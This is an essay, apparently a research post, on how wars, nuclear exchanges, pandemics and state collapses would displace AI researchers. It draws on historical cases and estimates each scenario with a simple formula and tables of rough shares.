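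Bad intelligence can also lead a government to consider killing the wrong person. In December 1944 American intelligence sent an armed agent, Moe Berg, to hear Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg was to shoot him if Germany seemed close to an atomic bomb. He decided against it, correctly, because Germany had given up trying to build one in time for the war.

In the early 1960s, Israeli agents threatened and attacked German engineers building rockets for Egypt. Most had left by the middle of the decade. West Germany had also offered them jobs at home, so it is impossible to say how many left out of fear.

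The largest recent campaign to kill scientists has been against Iran. Attackers killed at least five of its nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Israel killed at least 14 more in its strikes of June 2025, according to the Associated Press. The earlier deaths did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. In April 2021, five months after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the most senior scientist killed in those years, Iran raised its enrichment to 60%, its highest level until then. But Fakhrizadeh specialised in weapons work, which outsiders can hardly observe, so progress in enrichment is a poor measure of the effect of his death. The 2025 strikes also destroyed equipment, which makes the effect of losing the scientists even harder to isolate.

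Large, established programmes seem to survive such losses because their staff have trained successors and written down much of what they know. A small team that depended on a few people would be more vulnerable. Fear may also drive some survivors out of the field and make others more committed to it.

### Openness or control

Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, says that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). China's record supports him, because the country was already keeping a growing share of the elite AI researchers it educated before the government extended its travel-approval rules to private firms in May 2026. Good jobs at home and American visa policy probably explain much of the rise.

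Exit controls could reduce the number of researchers China has, because they bind only people who are already there. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks them important enough to put on a list. Researchers in America may also be more reluctant to move back if they expect to lose the right to leave again. Yang Zhilin returned to found Moonshot AI before China had such controls on private firms. A student in his position today would have to weigh the chance of founding a company against the risk that he and his family would be unable to travel once it succeeded. It is too early to tell how many will decide differently, because any effect would appear only in data from 2027 or later.

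Exit controls stop a sudden exodus better than improvements in pay or safety do. About three million people, many of them doctors and engineers, left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and very few got out afterwards. Ukraine barred most men from leaving on the first day of the invasion, but no government could have improved their pay or safety that quickly.

A government that holds researchers still has to get useful work out of them, which the Soviet Union found hard with the Germans it captured. Kapitsa did outstanding work because the Soviet government gave him almost everything he had had in Cambridge except the freedom to leave. A frontier AI researcher would need chips, good colleagues and some say over what to work on. A country that could offer all of this would usually not need to stop researchers from leaving.

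Countries that welcome refugee scientists risk admitting spies. The Allies took in Klaus Fuchs, but they also took in Frisch, Peierls, Bethe and Fermi, whose work helped them far more than Fuchs's spying hurt them during the war. Background checks and limits on access can reduce the danger from spies without turning away the other refugees, although Qian's case shows how much harm a clumsy investigation can do.

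For a leading AI country at peace, the evidence favours openness, with controls on a few real secrets. But most governments that expected a war next week would probably close the border first. They would benefit from an exit ban immediately, while the harm would fall on their successors, because some people would never come back and some students would never arrive.

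## Where AI researchers would go after four kinds of catastrophe

There appears to be no published study of where AI researchers would go after a war, a pandemic or the collapse of their country. The closest is a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre by Yadav and Reason on how Taiwan might keep its chip factories out of Chinese hands. They consider a "boatlift" of key engineers and judge it unlikely. A follow-up, *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, asks how long a boatlift would take and whether Taiwan could finish it in time.

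People who forecast AI progress mostly leave war out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes the AI Futures Project, a well-known forecasting group, for leaving a possible conflict over Taiwan out of its main forecasts. There is more research on how AI might cause or worsen wars, nearly all of it about great powers, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). That research contains little about what a war would do to the people who build AI.

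The forecasts for the four scenarios are inferences from earlier disasters and from where researchers work now, and nobody has measured the percentages in them.

### From the laboratory to a job abroad

The number of researchers who end up working on AI in another country depends on four things:

researchers in the affected area × share who survive × share who can leave × share admitted and put to work

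Suppose a city has 1,000 AI researchers. If 60% survive, 40% of the survivors can leave, and other countries admit half of those and put them to work on AI, then 120 researchers (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5) end up working on AI abroad.

| Share changed | Starting value | Result if it rises by 0.1 | Result if it rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 0.6 | 140 | 200 |
| Can leave | 0.4 | 150 | 300 |
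| Admitted and put to work | 0.5 | 144 | 240 |

Halving any one share cuts the result to 60. Raising the smallest share helps most, and generous visas have no effect if nobody can leave.

How many people survive depends largely on the attacker or the virus, although a government can save more people by evacuating a city in time. The home government has the most control over who can leave, unless an enemy has closed the airports. The host government decides whom to admit. Whether the newcomers then work on AI depends on employers, chips and electricity.

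Each share applies only to the people counted in the previous step. People who can leave a country at war often have a foreign passport or a job offer, so other countries would admit most of them even while turning away their colleagues. Multiplying averages for the whole profession would therefore give too low a number. The example, however, overestimates the number by assuming that everyone who can leave wants to.

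The formula also treats researchers as moving one by one, but employers can move whole teams. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 people in China, mostly engineers working on cloud computing and AI, to consider transferring to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. If one company employed most of the 1,000 researchers in the example, the actual number might be close to zero or close to 600, and 120 would be unlikely.

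The next table gives a rough guess for each scenario over about two years. The second share includes only people who are able and willing to leave.

| Scenario | Starting group of 1,000 | Survive | Leave | Admitted and put to work on AI | Working on AI abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | Researchers in Taiwan | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 69 |
| Nuclear exchange | Researchers in the cities hit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 |
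| Severe pandemic | Researchers in a badly affected country | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Collapse of the United States | Researchers in the United States | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 178 |

Any of these results could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the difference between the nuclear exchange and pandemic results means little. A more reliable conclusion is that in all four cases, most survivors would not be doing AI research abroad two years later.

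### Who left the Gulf in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested how skilled foreigners react to missile attacks when the border stays open. After American and Israeli air strikes, Iran fired on Gulf countries that host American forces, launching nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates. More than 60,000 residents left Dubai in March, a little over 1% of the population. Oman Observer's *'No other option'* (2026) reports that by July the city had 4.73 million people, more than before the war.

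British residents left at a much higher rate. About 30,000 of them, or one in eight, were outside the country by early April (The New Arab's *One in eight Britons left UAE amid Iran war* (2026)). Some were probably stuck abroad rather than fleeing, since airlines had cancelled more than 37,000 flights by mid-March (bne IntelliNews' *Dubai faces expat exodus as war shatters safe-haven reputation* (2026)).

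People with somewhere better to go were apparently the most likely to leave. A Syrian woman told the news agency AFP that she had stayed because she had no other option, and a Filipino shop worker said she earned ten times what she could at home. AI researchers could find good jobs in many countries, so they are more like the Britons. Some families split up. An Egyptian engineer in Kuwait sent his wife and daughter home and stayed at work. A researcher with a scarce job might do the same.

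The Gulf's data centres took longer to recover than its population. Amazon's damaged sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Iran has also named Stargate UAE as a possible target. This $30 billion data centre is under construction near an air base that hosts American troops. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which officials now expect to spread across the country, perhaps partly underground (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)).

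Before the war, the Emirates were one of the most successful recruiters. *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the country ranked second for net migration of AI talent, though that ranking probably reflects moves made before the attacks. By May, officials were studying tax breaks to bring skilled people back, according to *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (The New Arab, 2026). In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran failed to end the region's AI ambitions. He may well be right about the investment, but the Gulf is attractive to a researcher looking for refuge only in a catastrophe that does not make American bases a target.

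### A conventional war over Taiwan

China's military activity in the Western Pacific rose sharply in October and November 2026. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the cause was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. A war over Taiwan would still be the most direct threat to AI's chip supply, but Taiwan has few frontier researchers. It has many more engineers who design chips and servers for AI, including those at a large AI hardware centre that Google opened in Taipei in November 2025.

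Most of the engineers would survive. A report summarised by Taipei Times (2026) includes a "major war" scenario with 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties in Taiwan after several months of fighting. That is less than 0.5% of the population, and casualties normally include the wounded as well as the dead. Even if engineers near ports and industrial sites faced several times the average risk, 98% or 99% would survive.

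Getting out of Taiwan would be much harder. Ukraine is the best precedent, and only about 4% of its open-source developers had listed a new country nine months after the invasion, even though Ukraine borders countries that were willing to take its refugees. Taiwan is an island, so a blockade or a few damaged runways could trap almost everyone, including women and foreigners, who were free to leave Ukraine.

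Taiwan could build an exit ban on controls it already has. The Taiwan government's *New Procedures for Taiwan Entry / Exit* (2025) sets out special procedures for men aged 19 to 36 who live abroad but are registered in Taiwan. Taiwan also still closely monitors its citizens' departures, a practice that goes back to martial law (Fan, 2025, *Restrictions on citizens' exits reconsidered*). A ban might also cover some women, since Herald Business reports that the defence ministry plans to call up women who have left active service within the past 12 years. Ukraine has kept most of its own exit ban, although Worster (2025) argues in *The Right to Leave Ukraine* that the ban violates the main international treaty on civil rights and discriminates against men.

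The best chance to leave would come before the fighting started. RealClearPolicy's *An Operation Paperclip for Taiwan* (2022), which proposes secretly flying out a couple of thousand chip engineers, assumes about a month's warning. That would be plenty of time for someone with an American passport to buy a ticket, but people don't always act on warnings. American officials warned publicly for weeks that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and most Ukrainians stayed. Many Taiwanese have lived with Chinese threats all their lives and might not believe that a new warning was different.

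Yadav and Reason point out that an evacuation after the invasion would require Taiwan to hold out for some time, because China would stop key staff from leaving as soon as it took control. But during a long defence Taiwan would most need its men to fight and its factories to earn money, so the government that could best organise a boatlift would have strong reasons not to. In October 2022 Taiwan's defence minister said that none of the military's war games included evacuating TSMC's engineers, according to Taiwan News. The Truman Project's *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists* calls on the United States and its allies to prepare a plan, but nothing comparable exists for AI researchers.

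Japan and South Korea are the nearest destinations, and Yadav and Reason suggest both as temporary hosts for chip engineers. Japan is not ready for a large influx. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Japan in a Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2026) criticises the Japanese government for ignoring refugees from Taiwan in its evacuation planning and asking local authorities to prepare only for the first month. Japan could still easily accommodate a few hundred engineers with job offers. Many would probably go on to the United States, which has the most compute and most of the companies they already work with. Singapore would appeal to some because it would try to stay neutral and many people there speak Mandarin.

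If China won quickly, it would probably recruit Taiwanese engineers without moving them. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* describes substantial movement of staff between TSMC's factories in China and Chinese-owned chip companies, so Chinese managers may already know whom to approach. In occupied Germany, the Soviet Union also gave engineers jobs near their homes at first, and moved them east only when it feared losing them.

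### Chinese researchers in America during such a war

A war with China over Taiwan could disrupt the lives of more AI researchers in California than in Taiwan. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain or remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when that country invades or threatens to invade American territory. It covers those aged 14 or over who have not become American citizens, including green card holders. In the Second World War the government used it to intern noncitizens of Japanese, German and Italian descent, according to the Brennan Center. In March 2025 President Trump invoked it without a declared war to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang.

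The Washington Examiner opinion article *China's predatory incursion onto American campuses* argues that the president could invoke the Act if an invasion of Taiwan led to a declared war, and could use it against Chinese students even now. Congress has not declared war since 1942. But the Taipei Times scenario includes attacks on American bases in Guam, a US territory, and a president could argue that these were enough to invoke the Act without a declaration.

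Deporting Chinese AI researchers would hand their skills to the enemy, as the United States did with Qian Xuesen. American officials would do better to keep them in the country but away from sensitive work. In January 2026, a group of senators already urged the government to remove thousands of Chinese nationals from its energy laboratories to protect a national AI project (The Washington Times, 2026).

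Britain's treatment of enemy aliens in 1940 is probably the best guide. It interned thousands of refugees from Germany and Austria, including Klaus Fuchs and Max Perutz, a future Nobel laureate, and shipped both men to Canada. It brought them back by early 1941, and both soon went into war research. An American government might also relent once companies complained that half of an important team was missing. The comparison is imperfect because most of Britain's internees were refugees from the enemy government, while many Chinese researchers have parents in China whom the government there could threaten.

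Most Chinese researchers in America would probably stay there, some of them unable to do their old jobs. A few might reach Singapore if American officials let them go. The Chinese government would want them back and could offer them chips and senior positions, but it would have little means of getting them out. Very few American AI researchers would return from China, because few work there.

### A nuclear exchange that hits American and Chinese cities

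San Francisco, Seattle, Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai hold most of the world's frontier researchers, and all five would be plausible targets. A survival rate of 30% is close to arbitrary, since the actual rate would depend on the number of weapons and on whether people had time to leave the city. Survivors would mostly want to get to the countryside or to relatives, and few would be thinking about joining a laboratory in another country.

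Even someone who wanted to go abroad would need an aircraft, fuel, a working airport and a country willing to receive flights from a radioactive city. Travel might still be unsafe after the first exchange. *How will a nuclear war end* argues that if the combatants survive as organised states, they may go on fighting through a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

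The researchers who mattered most afterwards would be those who were already outside the United States and China. Suppose that there are 6,000 frontier researchers worldwide and that 10% of them work outside the two countries. By the shares in the table, the 5,400 in the two countries would supply only 32 researchers to the rest of the world, even if all 5,400 lived in cities that were hit. The other 600 would already be working in places such as London, Paris, Toronto and Zurich. Researchers from the two countries who were abroad on holiday or at a conference would add to the 600, and a large conference could add many. For example, thousands of researchers from the United States and China attended a major machine-learning conference in Singapore in April 2025.

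If the war stayed between the United States and China, London would have the strongest claim to become the field's new centre. Google DeepMind's staff there would already have colleagues, homes and some access to chips, though their company's American management might no longer exist. The British government would have strong reasons to take over the company's British operations and keep the researchers in the country. But Britain is an American ally with its own nuclear weapons, so it might be hit too, and having so many researchers in one city would then be a weakness.

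Within a year of a nuclear war, food could matter more than compute. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mainly through hunger, because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail around the world. Other researchers think much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, and a war with China would probably involve fewer weapons. But even a moderate fall in harvests could lead governments to stop exporting food and admitting people.

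| Possible refuge | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and western Europe | Frontier laboratories, many former colleagues | Possible targets; dependent on imported food and fuel |
| Australia | Large food surplus, its own coal and gas, data centres | Imports most of its liquid fuel; hosts American military facilities |
| New Zealand | Food, distance, mostly renewable electricity | Very little compute |
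| Brazil | Food, hydroelectric power, an established technology industry | Few frontier researchers know anyone there |
| India | Many AI engineers, ties to researchers abroad | 1.4 billion people to feed; possible war with Pakistan |
| Singapore | Data centres, good connections in Asia | Imports over 90% of its food |
| Gulf states | Energy, money, new data centres | Imported food, desalinated water, American bases |
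| Russia | Energy, its own food in normal years | Little compute; severe cooling at northern latitudes |

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study which islands could survive a nuclear winter, count Australia and New Zealand among the few that could probably still feed themselves. Australia is better suited to AI research because it also has large data centres and is English-speaking. But its government would probably give scarce flights and fuel to its own citizens, farmers and engineers before recruiting AI researchers.

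*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites 2021 research that named Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Bangkok, Jakarta and Lagos as emerging AI hubs. These cities are further from the strike zones and have engineers who could run existing models and keep servers working. None has experience building frontier models, so a handful of refugee researchers could help a great deal there if they had chips to use.

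Russia might try to recruit or seize survivors if it had stayed out of the war. In occupied Germany, the Soviet Union attracted engineers partly by feeding them, and food would be an even stronger incentive after a nuclear war. But Russia has recently been losing about 0.8% of its active scholars a year to migration, according to evidence that Ding cites.

Japan after 1945 is the closest historical case. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes how graduate students of the Tokyo meteorologist Shigekata Syono moved to the United States, which was then far richer than war-damaged countries, to work on computer weather forecasting. One of them, Syukuro Manabe, left in 1958 and later won a Nobel Prize for modelling the climate. The case is relevant to AI because these scientists went where the computers were. But Manabe left 13 years after the war, and he had an undamaged superpower to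 go to. If bombs destroyed the leading research centres of both AI powers, the survivors would have no equivalent of 1950s America.

Many of them would also stop working on AI. A country without reliable power would need people who could restore communications, ration fuel and plan deliveries, and AI researchers have the mathematical and engineering skills to help. They might never return to research. Many Soviet scientists who left research never did, even though the Soviet collapse didn't destroy any buildings.

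### A severe pandemic with closed borders

A pandemic would displace fewer researchers than any of the other scenarios. It would mainly strand people between countries, such as students about to start a doctorate, new recruits waiting for a visa, and staff visiting their parents. Everyone else would probably stay at home on government orders, and would often want to.

A disease deadlier than COVID-19 would close borders to researchers trying to leave as well as those trying to enter. Governments would have more reason to refuse exceptions and to stop people from leaving infected areas. The safest countries would be the hardest to enter, because their safety would depend on keeping travellers out.

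A determined government could still bring in a small group. In January 2021, while tens of thousands of Australian citizens were stuck abroad, Australia admitted about 1,200 tennis players, coaches and officials on charter flights and put them through two weeks of quarantine before the Australian Open. A government could do the same for fifty AI researchers, but the political backlash would be similar, and few governments would want to accept it when the researchers could work from where they were.

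Because AI researchers can work remotely, few would need to move, and as many as 80% of those who did could be admitted and put to work. A company could keep paying a researcher stuck in another country and give them access to its chips. Remote work might fail in a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. If a tenth of power-station and network staff died and many others refused to go to work, data centres would lose power or connections, and researchers would have the same trouble wherever they lived.

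Governments would probably want to redirect researchers already in the country more than recruit others from abroad. In March 2020 the Royal Society asked modellers from other fields to help British epidemiologists, and DeepMind published predicted structures for several coronavirus proteins. With today's models, officials would have more reason than in 2020 to ask AI companies for staff and computing time to help design vaccines and drugs. That would take researchers off their usual projects without relocating them, and make governments reluctant to let them leave the country.

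The larger movement could come later, and restrictions might cause more of it than the disease. Hong Kong's strict restrictions drove out bankers, lawyers and other professionals in 2022, a loss that bne IntelliNews says took years to reverse. Countries that reopened sooner could recruit researchers who were tired of isolation. Singapore was among the places that benefited from Hong Kong's restrictions, and it could attract AI staff from China in the same way if Chinese officials let them leave.

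COVID-19 is the best comparison for the border closures. It is a poor guide to the deaths, because it mostly killed older people and the median AI researcher is young. A disease that killed many people in their thirties would leave fewer researchers and make the survivors much less willing to fly.

### If the United States collapsed

In this scenario the American government can no longer pay its officials or enforce its laws, while China stays intact. Almost all American AI researchers survive, and the government can do little to stop them from leaving. Canada is a short drive from Seattle, and many researchers are foreigners with another country to go to.

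The Soviet collapse, the nearest precedent, is a reason for caution about how many would leave. Only about 9% of active Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and far more scientists changed jobs at home. The 30% estimate is higher to allow for the many foreigners in American AI and for their savings and contacts abroad. CSET's *Immigration policies an ongoing concern to AI researchers* reports that at least two-thirds of the AI researchers surveyed would have considered moving to a country with conditions that suited them. But considering a move is easier than making one, and the survey predates current pay offers and the idea of an American collapse.

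The Soviet comparison fails mainly because companies, not the state, pay most frontier researchers. Google has data centres on several continents and a laboratory in London, so it could move teams and keep paying them, as Yandex's Dutch parent did. A company with nearly all its chips and investors in America would have much less to offer. Its researchers might have to leave individually, with shares they couldn't sell.

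*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines economic warfare bursting America's AI bubble while China's industry becomes the world leader. If only the AI industry failed, the American state would survive, along with its universities, banks and army. Most citizens and permanent residents would find other technical work there. Visa holders who lost their jobs would be the first to leave, because they would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor.

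China would have the strongest motive to recruit after a state collapse, and the most compute to offer. It would have the best chance of attracting Chinese-born researchers. Some already feel unwelcome in America. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% felt racially profiled by the US government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A collapse would also remove many of their reasons for staying. But those who went back might not be allowed to leave again, and researchers who spoke no Chinese would also have to work in a country that has never employed many foreigners.

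Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe would probably get most of the others. Researchers have former colleagues there and know the universities, and Canada has experience of quickly recruiting people who hold American visas. Their governments would also want to keep frontier researchers away from China. But these countries lack compute, and the world's largest stock of chips would be stuck in a country without a functioning government. Europe could therefore employ many of the researchers but give few of them work like their old jobs. Some might do better to stay near the American data centres, particularly if a state government or the army could protect the buildings and keep the power on.

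Many of India's own graduates would return there, where they would have family and a large software industry to work in. India's public AI programme had about 38,000 advanced chips in 2025, enough for useful research but a small fraction of what a leading American company uses. Other countries could expand existing schemes. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's Web Geniuses Go* lists Japan, Australia and the Emirates among those offering researchers relocation support or funding.

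The Emirates could gain more researchers than their size suggests. According to The Straits Times, they agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, and they would have no reason to keep that agreement if the United States could no longer supply them. They could then buy Chinese hardware and offer tax-free salaries to both American and Chinese researchers. Whether researchers came would depend partly on the risk of an Iranian attack. Iran might have less reason to attack if there were no American troops at the air base, but the Emirates would have fewer defences if it did.

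### If China collapsed

A collapse in China would affect more researchers than one in America but would probably send a smaller share abroad, because most Chinese AI researchers have never worked in another country. Perhaps 10% to 15% would leave within two years, which is closer to the Soviet rate than to the guess for America.

The United States would be the natural destination. It has the most compute, and thousands of Chinese researchers there could vouch for former classmates, as early émigrés did for their colleagues in the 1930s. American officials would also want to keep Chinese AI and weapons expertise away from Russia, Iran and North Korea. But after the Soviet Union dissolved, Congress took ten months to pass a special visa law for its scientists, and AI companies could release two or three new generations of models in that time. The 2020 order restricting entry by graduates of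 universities with military links would also keep out some of the people the United States most wanted to stop from working for other countries.

Singapore could act faster. It already has Mandarin speakers, data centres and some Chinese AI companies, but a city of about six million people could absorb only a few thousand researchers and their families. Japan is close and short of engineers, but language would be a barrier. The Gulf states could offer more money and compute than either, as long as their own war had ended.

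It is hard to predict whether anyone would still enforce China's exit controls. Unpaid border guards might let people through, freely or for a bribe. Provincial leaders or army commanders might instead stop researchers in their territory from leaving, since a working AI team would help them in a struggle for power. DeepSeek's staff would face another obstacle if the company still held their passports, as it reportedly did in 2025. The company could then decide whether almost the whole team left together or hardly anyone did.
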